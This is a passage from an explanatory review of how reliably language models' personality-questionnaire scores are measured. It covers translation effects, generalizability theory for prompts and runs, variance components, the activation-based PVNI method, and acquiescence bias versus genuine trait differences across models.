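The neuroticism gap between Turkish and English is 1.87 points, about one standard deviation (SD) among the Spanish students in the comparison sample. With SDs of 1.41 and 2.38 across runs, the standard error of the difference is 0.28, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

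Scoring explains most of the largest gap in the table, which is on the Lie scale, but not the gap in neuroticism. The Spanish version scores the Lie scale in the opposite direction, so its 2.03 corresponds to 3.97 in the other languages, which is still 0.83 points below English. Ferreira and colleagues mention no such scoring difference for neuroticism.

The neuroticism scores in the other five languages are within 0.58 points of one another, so the Turkish translation may be the problem, with some questions worded more strongly than in English. A single question can change the score by at most one point, so the model must have answered at least two differently. The difference could still start with one question if the model's earlier answers influence its later ones. The English SD implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the six neuroticism answers within a run, compared with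 0.22 in Turkish.

The model may also describe itself differently in Turkish. All four Turkish scores are more flattering than the English ones, with higher extraversion and Lie scores and lower neuroticism and psychoticism. When GPT-4o played 826 Spanish students, it again scored lower on neuroticism in Turkish (2.17) than in English (3.08). The difference is therefore not confined to the model without a persona, but both tests used the same Turkish questions, so the translation could still be the cause. A second, independent Turkish translation would help to separate the two explanations. If it gave a neuroticism score near 3, the wording of the first translation would be the likely cause.

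Translating the answer options can also introduce errors. Huang and colleagues found that Google Translate had translated "a little agree" into a Korean phrase meaning "hardly agree", and they corrected it. They checked only a sample of their translations, so other errors may remain.

*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, at a temperature of 1, gave significantly more stigmatising answers in Chinese than in English on six of seven measures. Because the difference appears on several questionnaires, one bad translation is less likely to explain it. These are attitude scales, not personality tests, but the results suggest that language can shift a model's answers in a consistent direction.

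The effect of language may depend on the role the model plays. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the traits expressed in English and Japanese dialogues, as rated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Large differences appeared only in a few combinations of personality, role and style.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, with five runs per language and each item in its own conversation. They repeated the tests with a second prompt with the same meaning. Answers from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little between prompts, while those from other models changed more, in some cases mainly in one language. GPT-5.4 also had the smallest differences between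 Chinese and English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 were among the models with larger differences.

An unannounced model update, rather than the wording, could have caused some of these changes, because the researchers used one prompt in April 2026 and the other in June. Missing answers complicate the language comparison. Kimi K2 gave no valid answer to 34% of items in English and 6% in Chinese, even after up to five attempts per item. Shao and colleagues averaged the valid answers, so a trait's English and Chinese scores may be based on different items.

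Direct evidence on option order in recent models is scarcer. Shao and colleagues did not vary it. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) presented the BFI-44 in two opposite option orders as standard, which guards against order effects but does not show that they have disappeared. *From Prompts to Constructs* reports that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduces sensitivity to surface features only partly and unevenly. In PERSIST, rewording the items still changed the answers of the four larger models more than reordering them did.

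Response format also remains a concern. *FATE-5* (2026), a paper on controlling the traits that models express, cites evidence that rating scales and forced choices between statements can give substantially different estimates of a model's personality, and recommends using several questionnaires and question formats. GPT-5.4's results suggest that some newer models are fairly robust to a change of instruction, but these results cannot be compared directly with the 2023 figures, which came from different questionnaires and measures of change.

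## How many runs and prompts a dependable score needs

A researcher with a budget of 20 runs per model can spend them all on one prompt or spread them over several. Generalizability theory predicts how dependable the average score will be in each case. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published the theory in 1972 for tests of people, whose scores can depend on the rater, the items and the occasion. With language models, the prompt and the run take the place of the rater and the occasion.

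### The parts of a score

The theory treats each observed trait score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + run error

The model effect is the difference between one model's long-run average and the average of all models. The prompt effect is the shift a prompt causes in every model's score, and the interaction is the additional shift it causes in one model's score. The run error is the remainder, which comes mainly from random draws and rounding. For example, an extraversion score of 3.95 could be the sum of an overall mean of 3.5, a model effect of +0.2, a prompt effect of +0.3, an interaction of −0.1 and a run error of +0.05.

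A single score does not reveal these parts. But if several models answer several prompts, with at least two runs for each combination, a researcher can estimate how much each part varies. These variances are the variance components. The theory assumes that the parts are independent, so the components add up to the total variance. The dependability of an average over P prompts, with R runs of each, is then:

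dependability = V_model / [V_model + (V_prompt + V_interaction) / P + V_run / (P × R)]

Like the ICC, this is the share of the variance that comes from differences between models. The formula also predicts this share for untried designs.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the variance between models is 0.04, the prompt effect and the interaction together have a variance of 0.05, and the variance between runs is 0.01. One prompt run once gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.05 + 0.01), or 0.40. Running the same prompt 20 times reduces the run variance to 0.0005 but leaves the 0.05 untouched, so dependability only rises to 0.44. Ten prompts run twice each reduce the prompt variance to 0.005 and give 0.88, for the same number of runs:

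| Design (invented example) | Runs per model | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 run | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 prompt, 20 runs | 20 | 0.44 |
| 2 prompts, 10 runs each | 20 | 0.61 |
| 5 prompts, 4 runs each | 20 | 0.79 |
| 10 prompts, 2 runs each | 20 | 0.88 |
| 20 prompts, 1 run each | 20 | 0.93 |

Under this formula, a new prompt is always at least as useful as another run of an old one, because it also adds a run. But a researcher needs more than one run per combination to tell an interaction from run error, and so to know whether writing more prompts is worth the effort. With one run per prompt, this example would take six prompts to reach a dependability of 0.8 and 14 to reach 0.9.

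These figures count every shift in a score as error, including shifts that affect all models equally. If the aim is only to compare models that receive the same prompts, the shared prompt effect cancels out. If that effect accounts for 0.02 of the 0.05, one prompt run once gives a dependability of 0.50, and ten prompts run twice each give 0.92. These higher figures do not apply when comparing scores from two papers that used different prompts. Dependability is also lower when the models are more alike. With a variance of 0.01 between models and every shift counted as error, ten prompts run twice each would give only 0.65.

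### What repeating one prompt measures

In the example, a model's score has an SD of 0.1 from run to run. After 20 runs of one prompt, the standard error is 0.022, and the researcher could report a 95% interval of ±0.04. This interval is right for the model's score on that prompt. But the choice of prompt contributes an SD of 0.22, which more runs of the same prompt don't reduce. The interval for the model's average over all comparable prompts is therefore ±0.44, ten times as wide.

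Lin suggests between 5 and 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or enough to narrow the 95% interval for the mean to ±0.2 or less on a five-point scale. If the trait-level SD is 0.3, this takes about nine runs. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, GPT-4o's extraversion score had an SD of 2.59 on a 0–6 scale, so an equally narrow interval (±0.3 on that scale) would take about 290 runs.

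Following this rule tells a researcher nothing about the prompt component, because all the runs use the same prompt. Lin treats consistency across equivalent prompts separately, as parallel-forms reliability, and recommends testing it by varying the phrasing, option labels, option order and punctuation.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used five versions of a prompt to have three language models judge 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two model answers is better. Messing then calculated 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 100 pairs, the intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts reasonably often. With 2,000 pairs, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the additional data had narrowed the interval around the result for that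 one judge and prompt.

### Conditions to report, not errors to average

Messing treats prompts as a random sample but temperature as a fixed condition, like the dose of a drug. Researchers usually have no reason to prefer one wording of an instruction to another, so they can treat the effect of a particular wording as random and average it out. Temperatures are not interchangeable in this way. In the worked item from the section on temperature, the mean answers at temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 average 3.93, which does not describe the model at any of the three settings and would change if someone added a fourth. It makes more sense to choose and report one temperature, and to list scores at others separately.

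Deciding which prompts belong in the sample is harder. Messing regards prompts as interchangeable only if they have the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A test with multiple-choice exam questions shows why this rule matters. Four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt-related components together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average. A fifth prompt did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off early. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70%.

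By the same rule, the sample for a personality test should include paraphrased instructions, but probably not different numbers of items per prompt. Averaging over prompts with one item and prompts with 20 would hide the large shift that Salecha and colleagues found in GPT-4's scores. The number of items per prompt is therefore better treated like temperature, and so is the choice between answering directly and reasoning first.

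### Measured components

Three studies from 2026 estimated how much prompts, runs and other choices contribute to the variation in language models' answers. One measured safety ratings and exam accuracy, another measured cultural values, and the third measured accuracy with personas. None measured personality, so their figures can guide the design of a personality study but cannot replace a pilot.

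In Messing's study of safety ratings, three judge models rated 141 chatbot replies. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and disagreements between judges about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Differences in how the wording of the judges' prompt affected each judge accounted for 12.4%. The wording by itself and noise between repetitions each accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many ratings. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would require 120 times as many ratings as one judge and one prompt, and would reduce the standard error by only about another 5%.

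A personality test with numerical answers has no judge, so it lacks the largest of these components. The judge matters again when another model scores open-ended answers. Messing's exam questions are a sample from a large subject area, and differences between them made up about 80% of the variance. By contrast, a researcher who reports a BFI-44 score keeps the 44 items fixed and can ignore this component. A researcher who makes a claim about extraversion in general must account for it, because the eight extraversion items are only a small sample of the statements that could measure that trait.

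Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the effects of both seeds and prompts. Twelve models answered ten questions from an international survey of values, on subjects such as trust, religion and abortion. Each model answered every question with ten random seeds and a single prompt, then with 30 prompts that combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". For 49 of the 117 valid pairs of model and question (42%), the SD across seeds plus the SD across prompts was larger than the SD between the models' average answers.

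Adding SDs overstates the noise, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge, because the variances of independent errors add up, not their SDs. In the eight open models other than Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio exceeds 1 for 36 of 79 pairs by their method, but for only about 28 when variances are added. When variances are added, a ratio of 1 corresponds to a dependability of about 0.5 for a single answer.

The data from these eight models do not fit the invented example, in which prompts mattered more than runs. The SD across seeds was larger in 43 pairs and the SD across prompts in 16, while the other 20 showed no variation of either kind. There are several possible reasons:

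- The open models ran at a temperature of 1 when the seed varied but at 0 when the prompt varied. Greedy decoding hides any shift that is too small to change the leading answer.
- The 30 prompts were very similar to one another. A wider range of prompts would probably have a larger variance.
- The SDs are for single answers. Random errors partly cancel in a trait score that averages eight or more separate items, but a prompt that pushes all of the items in the same direction keeps its full effect.

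Repeating a single prompt can make an unusual answer look certain. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an SD of 0 across seeds on every question, because the researchers ran it at deterministic settings. When they asked it how justifiable homosexuality is, it gave the same answer all ten times with the first prompt, but a different answer with 25 of the other 29 prompts.

In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave five open models 41 personas, such as a biologist or a religious person, and about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested 48 settings, combining four ways of assigning the persona, four question templates and three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1). The average difference in accuracy between two settings ranged from 1 percentage point for Qwen2.5 7B to 6.6 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. When only one factor varied, the question template generally caused the most instability and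 temperature the least. The best- and worst-performing personas also changed between a stable and an unstable setting.

The comparison between templates and temperature is not entirely even. Some templates required an explanation and others only an answer, and those requiring an explanation were the least stable. Under Messing's rule, prompts that differ in this way are not interchangeable, so part of the template effect comes from a condition that researchers should hold fixed. One of the study's three measures also slightly disadvantages the templates because it is based on the share of questions that a persona answers correctly in every setting. That share can fall but not rise as settings are added, and there were four templates but three temperatures.

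The studies in earlier sections allow a rough comparison of how much personality scores vary across runs and across settings. Wang and colleagues ran one prompt 100 times on GPT-4o and found SDs of 0.10 to 0.19 for its trait scores. Huang and colleagues tried 2,500 settings on GPT-4-Turbo and found SDs of 0.72 to 0.87. The smallest variance across settings is about 14 times the largest variance across runs. But the studies used different models and questionnaires, the settings included ten languages, and GPT-3.5 varied much less across the same settings. The ratio for an ordinary set of paraphrases could be far smaller.

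A pilot study can measure the components for a particular test. It needs a few models, several prompts and at least two runs of each combination. In one of Messing's applications, a pilot led to the same general advice as a full study eight times its size.

### Ways to steady a score

Reading the answer probabilities removes the sampling error when each item is asked in a separate conversation. In the invented example, this is equivalent to running each prompt an unlimited number of times, so a single prompt still gives a dependability of only 0.44. The method requires a provider that returns token probabilities. It also doesn't work directly for models that reason before they answer, because the sampled reasoning still varies. If earlier answers stay in the context, the researcher must still choose which answer to record before asking the next item.

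Part of the prompt effect comes from the order of the answer options. Presenting the scale once from low to high and once from high to low doubles the number of runs. It reduces the effect of a preference for the first option but doesn't remove it completely, as the example in the section on wording showed. The other 118 possible orders of five options would scramble the scale and might cause new errors.

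A more radical approach does without self-ratings. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose measuring traits from a model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute as they process text. Their method is called Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI). For extraversion, it works as follows:

1. The model answers a set of questions three times, with instructions to be extraverted, instructions to be introverted and neutral instructions.
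2. The researchers average the activations for each set of answers. The introverted and extraverted averages define the two ends of a line.
3. They project the neutral average onto this line and record its position as a fraction, from 0 at the introverted end to 1 at the extraverted end.
4. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rates the extraversion of the answers at both ends from 0 to 100. The fraction then converts the two ratings into a score.

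If the introverted answers are rated 10, the extraverted ones are rated 90, and the neutral average is 60% of the way along the line, the score is 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58.

Ma and colleagues compared PVNI with two questionnaires and with direct ratings of open-ended answers. They used ten variants of the questions for each method. For two of the traits, the SDs across variants were:

| Trait and model | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Open-ended answers | PVNI |
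|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.5 | 12.8 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
| Extraversion, Llama 3 8B | 9.8 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Neuroticism, Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Neuroticism, Llama 3 8B | 10.4 | 8.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

PVNI had the smallest SD in every case, although for Qwen's agreeableness it was only slightly smaller than that of open-ended answers (0.68 against 0.69). However, the variants were not equivalent, because those for the questionnaires reworded the same items, while those for the other two methods used different questions about the same trait.

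PVNI separates Qwen and Llama by 8.1 points on extraversion, several times the SD, so its small SD there does not come from giving all models nearly the same score. On the 120-item questionnaire they are 7.3 points apart, about one SD or less. But the two models' order depends on the method, and a smaller SD does not show which order is right. Llama scores higher with PVNI (51 against 43), and Qwen scores higher when the judge rates the open-ended answers directly (59 against 39).

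PVNI also requires access to internal activations, which rules out models available only through an API, and takes about two hours of GPU time per model. A stricter or more lenient outside judge would change its scores. Ma and colleagues point out that the judge is needed only for the two ends of the scale, but every score lies between those ends. They also acknowledge that a model's neutral behaviour may not lie on the line between the two extremes.

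Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) changes the model instead of the measurement. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 2,100 personal essays, each labelled with the writer's Big Five profile, then gave the models a personality questionnaire with three different prompts. They report that the SD of the answers fell by about 15% to 33%.

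This reduction is hard to interpret. The published figures are SDs according to the text but variances according to the table's caption. If they are variances, the SDs fell by only about 8% to 18%. The caption also says that the calculation covers 32 personality types, one for each combination of high and low on the five traits. If the figures include differences between these types, some of the spread is desirable. A model that followed its assigned type perfectly might answer an item with 5 for half of the types and 1 for the other half, which gives an SD of 2. A smaller spread could then mean that the model followed its assigned personality less closely.

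The trained models expressed the assigned profiles poorly. They matched all five traits for at most three of the 32 types, compared with one expected by chance, and Gemma 7B had already matched three before training. Fine-tuning also cannot improve the measurement of an existing model, because it creates a new model and the scores describe that one. Fine-tuning may be more useful to a developer who wants a chatbot to describe itself consistently.

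### What a study should report

Lin asks researchers to report the provider, the exact model version, the query dates and the sampling settings, and to share their prompts, raw answers and code. For a personality score, the following details also matter:

- **Context:** the number of items in each prompt, their order, any persona or system prompt, and whether earlier answers remained in the conversation.
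- **Scoring:** the direction of the answer scale, the treatment of reverse-keyed items, and the number of invalid answers and what happened to them.
- **Design:** the number of prompts, the number of runs per prompt, and the rule for when to stop.
- **Variation:** the trait-level SD across runs and the trait-level SD across prompts, as separate figures.

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend choosing the system prompt before the study begins and reporting results for at least one alternative. Otherwise, researchers can try several prompts and report only the most interesting result. In their data, a change of tone alone moved one model on a map of cultural values by as much as the distance between some countries.

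A confidence interval should come with a statement of what varied. Messing advises readers to treat an interval from repeated runs alone as a lower bound on the uncertainty. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of how well models do tasks on a computer's command line, the published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. After Messing included variation from the software that connects the models to the computer, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

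Runs are also not equivalent to respondents, and Lin warns against analysing them as if they were independent. Suppose two models in the invented example each take the test 500 times with one prompt. The difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.006, so a gap of 0.02 would be statistically significant. But if the interaction between model and prompt has a variance of 0.03, the gap varies across prompts with an SD of 0.24, and another prompt could easily reverse it.

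Raw answers to the individual items allow other researchers to check the scoring later, which the averages published by Gupta and colleagues do not.

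## Whether the scores tell models apart

Suppose 50 models answer 4 to every item of every questionnaire, in every run. Their trait scores are perfectly stable but don't distinguish the models from one another. Reliability is the share of the variance that lies between models, so even slight random variation between runs would make it about zero.

Suppose that 25 of the 50 models always answer 4 and the other 25 always answer 2. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, where agreement counts towards the trait, the ICC and Cronbach's alpha are both 1, even though the answers don't depend on the items' content. On a scale where half of the items are reverse-keyed, all the models score 3. Studies from 2026 found signs of both problems in real models.

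### Small differences among 244 models

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, first assessed the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires (how well the items suit what the test is supposed to describe). Items adapted to language models could have sufficient content validity, but the original items for people did not. The team then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores.

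If the total standard deviation is 1 point, 3% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.17 points between models. The other 97% may not all be error, because scores can also differ between traits in a way that all models share. But a between-model variance of 0.03 makes models difficult to compare. With the prompt and run variances from the invented example in the previous section, one run of one prompt would have a dependability of only 0.33.

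Zierahn and colleagues also checked whether the answers form the usual five factors, groups of items that rise and fall together across respondents. In the models, four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or more. At 0.92, one trait accounts for 85% of the variance in another, so a model's four scores contain little more information than one score would.

Training may explain part of this. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had more socially desirable scores than their base versions. If tuning moves some models further in this direction than others, their scores on all desirable traits will rise together, and separate factors will be hard to find.

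Response bias is another possible explanation. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) did not find the five personality factors in models' answers, and reported that models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted".

### Two items that separate trait from bias

"Is talkative" is a forward-keyed item for extraversion, and "is reserved" is a reverse-keyed one. Let t be the distance of a model's extraversion from the midpoint of 3, and b its tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item. Without random error, its answers are:

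answer to "is talkative" = 3 + t + b

answer to "is reserved" = 3 − t + b

With both items, t is half the difference between the answers, and b is the average of the answers minus 3. A model that answers 4 to both has t = 0 and b = 1. A model that answers 4 to "Is talkative" and 2 to the other item has t = 1 and b = 0. You can't distinguish these two models from "Is talkative" alone, because both answer 4 to it.

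Flipping the answer to "is reserved" gives 6 − (3 − t + b), or 3 + t − b. The average of the two items is then 3 + t, so the bias has cancelled. In general, if a fraction p of a scale's items are reverse-keyed, the trait score is:

trait score = 3 + t + (1 − 2p) × b

If a scale has only forward-keyed items, its score includes the whole bias, b. In the BFI-44, the openness score includes 0.6b, the extraversion score 0.25b and the agreeableness score 0.11b.

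The two explanations also make opposite predictions about the answers before flipping. If models differ only in extraversion, those that give "is talkative" a high number give "is reserved" a low one, and the correlation across models is −1. If they differ only in bias, both answers rise together and the correlation is +1. When trait and bias are independent, and each side is an average of enough items for random error to be negligible, the correlation r is:

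r = (variance of b − variance of t) / (variance of b + variance of t)

Bias therefore accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the variation, so trait and bias contribute equally when the correlation r is 0.

### Bias in 56 models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this test to 56 instruction-tuned models. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including three Claude and three GPT-5.4 models. All took the 300-item IPIP-NEO at temperature 0, with each item in its own conversation. The human comparison data came from an archive of 20,993 people.

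Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, which makes the questionnaire well suited to the test. The correlations between average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items were:

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models with varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
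| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

Every correlation is negative for people and positive for models. By the formula above, bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation between people but 81% to 90% of the variation between models. Five models gave the same number to all 300 items, and without them bias still accounts for 78% to 87% of the variation between models.

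Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the open models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.29 to reach significance, so model size could still have a modest effect.

The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their median bias matched that of individual people on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers were weaker than the open models' but still well outside the negative range found in people. The figure of 81% to 90% comes from a panel made up mostly of small and medium-sized open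 models, and the ten proprietary models are too few to give a reliable figure of their own.

People show a similar bias in surveys called acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any assertion. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of the effect. But Meyer and colleagues found a bias in both directions, as some models tended to choose high numbers and others low ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found the same with yes-or-no questions, where some models were strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". A general habit of pleasing the user would push all models towards agreement, so it does not explain this pattern well.

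Each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size, especially within one questionnaire, so the bias can produce high retest reliability as easily as a trait can.

### How bias produces a high alpha

Meyer and colleagues then extended the analysis to 29 instruments, counting each scale or task separately. Five were the Big Five scales, and 24 came from a set of questionnaires and behavioural tasks about risk that 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study. Tasks can have reverse-keyed items too. If the riskier lottery is option B in half the problems and option A in the rest, a model that always picks B chooses the riskier lottery only half the time.

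For each instrument, the team calculated the average correlation between items after flipping the scores of reverse-keyed items. This average determines Cronbach's alpha for a given number of items. Across the 29 instruments, it fell almost in a straight line as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95, 95% CI −0.98 to −0.90). On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation was 0.61, and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero. The relationship was much weaker in people (r = −0.41), whose answers remained consistent on balanced scales.

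The algebra predicts this result if bias dominates. Two items with the same key share the trait and the bias, and each raises their correlation. Once the reverse-keyed item is flipped, two items with opposite keys contain the bias with opposite signs, so the bias lowers their correlation. On a balanced scale of four items, four of the six pairs have opposite keys, so pure bias makes the average correlation slightly negative, which makes alpha negative too. Meyer and colleagues found negative alphas, down to −0.52 on one task.

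They repeated the test under ten conditions that varied whether earlier items were visible, how they obtained the answer and which end of the scale came first. The correlation across instruments stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, and splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters barely changed it. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which models can misread, but leaving out the negated items changed the Big Five correlations by no more than 0.08.

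Bias also lets a researcher change a model's profile by choosing which items to use. Under the algebra, a score from forward-keyed items alone is 3 + t + b, and a score from reverse-keyed items alone is 3 + t − b, so the two differ by 2b. This gap, averaged over the instruments that allowed the comparison, was about five times as large in the open models as in the average person, and about two and a half times as large in the proprietary ones. The comparison understates individual people's bias, because averaging thousands of people cancels out opposite biases.

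### What a balanced scale leaves

The title of the paper suggests that published trait scores are mostly bias, but this depends on the scale. If bias accounts for 85% of the variation between models and trait for 15%, the formula for the trait score gives the following results, ignoring random error:

| Scale | Reverse-keyed items | Share of between-model variance in the trait score that comes from the trait |
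|---|---|---|
| Only forward-keyed items | None | 15% |
| BFI-44 openness | 2 of 10 | 33% |
| BFI-44 extraversion | 3 of 8 | 74% |
| BFI-44 agreeableness | 4 of 9 | 93% |
| IPIP-NEO-300 neuroticism | 27 of 60 | 95% |

Ordinary scoring of the IPIP-NEO-300 therefore removes most of the bias that Meyer and colleagues found in the test. Their criticism still applies fully to scales with few reverse-keyed items, including openness in the BFI-44 and many risk questionnaires. On balanced scales, the problem is that little variation between models remains, as Zierahn and colleagues also found.

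The remaining 15% may include more than personality. A model that agrees with flattering statements and rejects unflattering ones gives opposite answers to "is helpful" and "is rude", just as a truly agreeable respondent would. Meyer and colleagues therefore count social desirability as part of the trait rather than the bias. The shift that Salecha and colleagues produced by putting more items in the prompt would then appear mostly as a change in t, and balancing the scale would not remove it.

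### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

If a general response tendency shapes the answers, models should differ in similar ways on largely unrelated questionnaires. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, first released in May 2026, tested this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, anxiety and religion. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then looked for the principal component, the weighted sum of the 45 scores that captures the most variation between models.

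The first component captured 47.1% of the variance, and the second 12.0%. With 45 unrelated questionnaires, the first would capture about 8% by chance. The actual first component correlated above 0.5 in absolute value with 32 of the 45 scores.

However, the method makes a strong shared component more likely. The researchers weighted the items of each questionnaire by how strongly they belonged to its first factor, the main pattern in the models' own answers, rather than using the usual trait scores. The BFI-2 thus contributes one number instead of five, and that number is likely to reflect any general tendency more than the five separate traits would.

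The researchers call the component the Pinocchio dimension because they think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have human experiences. When they tested this by asking the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models fell by about 61%. The models disagreed much less on items such as picturing a remembered scene with closed eyes, as expected if models differ in what they claim about themselves. But disagreement fell just as sharply on an item about persisting until a task is finished, which requires no inner life.

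Three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, also rated the content of the items. Agreement with an item was more strongly associated with a high score on the component the more the item concerned inner life (standardised coefficient 0.23). Social desirability had a larger effect in the opposite direction (−0.41). Together, the six rated properties explained only 22.1% of the differences between items.

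A tendency to agree could account for some of the rest. The analysis used the raw numbers, and seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS. In its standard form, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the researchers kept that scale, models with high scores on the component also agreed more with these items, including "How I dress is important to me" and "I often act on the spur of the moment". Reversing the BIS/BAS answers and repeating the analysis would show how much the tendency to agree contributes.

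Models from the same company can score very differently on the component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54. The component therefore distinguishes models, but none of the 45 questionnaires was designed to measure it.

### Studies that find clear differences

Shao and colleagues found significant differences between their nine models on 19 of 20 dimensions after correcting for the number of tests, and on 18 with a rank-based test. Repeated runs of one model were much more alike than runs of different models, and they could identify a model from its pattern of answers and missing answers. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou had also found significant differences between six small models on four of the Big Five traits.

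Significance tests of this kind compare the gap between models with the variation between runs, so a steady bias can produce a significant result as easily as a trait can. Identifying a model from its answers has the same limitation, because a consistent preference for high numbers also helps identify it.

In the results from Shao and colleagues, the dimensions that separated the models most were dominance and anti-egalitarianism, two attitudes towards social hierarchy. This result is harder to attribute to bias. In the standard 16-item questionnaire, each dimension has four forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items, so a preference for high or low numbers cancels out. Missing answers are also an unlikely cause, since fewer than 3.4% of the answers on these dimensions were missing.

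A preference for the middle of the scale could still contribute to the differences between models' scores. Most of the models rejected hierarchy, and a model that rejects it mildly scores higher than one that rejects it strongly, even if they differ only in how readily they choose extreme answers. Keying does not remove this tendency, and Meyer and colleagues did not model it.

Text written by different models is also easy to tell apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to identify which of five models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, reply that the program relied mostly on surface style, such as characteristic phrases and formatting. They compare this style to response bias in a questionnaire.

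Their own study looked for differences that remain after removing such general tendencies. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, including how positive, concrete or moral they are. Each model rated each word five times at a temperature of 1. Kriegmair and Wulff then divided each rating into parts:

rating = overall mean + word effect + model bias + model-by-word effect + random error

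The word effect is the part of a rating common to all the models, and the bias is a model's tendency to rate everything high or low. The model-by-word effect is a consistent departure from what those two predict, such as when one model repeatedly rates "gambling" as less moral than its bias and the word effect would suggest.

This effect accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. In simulated data without such an effect, the estimate never exceeded 0.033%. A model's deviations on one property were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from other models' deviations.

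These results are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this one. Two models can differ repeatedly on "likes parties" and "takes charge" without differing in extraversion, if one scores higher on the first item and the other on the second. To differ on a trait, they must differ in the same direction on most of its items, once reverse-worded items are flipped. Meyer and colleagues' formula treats differences confined to single items as noise, even if they recur in every run. These differences are enough to recognise a model, but averaging the items into a trait score removes much of them.

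### Whether the differences survive a new prompt

Kriegmair and Wulff corrected for bias and random error but not for the effect of the prompt. They used one set of instructions per property, so some of the model-by-word effect may come from how each model responds to those particular instructions. They list the influence of context as an open question.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* directly compares two prompts. One left open who was answering, and the other told the models to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own functioning came closest to the human experience in the item. The researchers ranked the models under each prompt by a score closely related to the first component (r = 0.86), and the two rankings correlated at only 0.48.

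The prompts are not interchangeable by Messing's rule, because they concern different respondents. If they were, a dependability of 0.8 would require about five of them. Paraphrases of one instruction would probably agree better. But published studies use both kinds of instruction, and the comparison suggests that their rankings of models may differ considerably. The correlation could be higher or lower for a Big Five trait, which this score does not measure.

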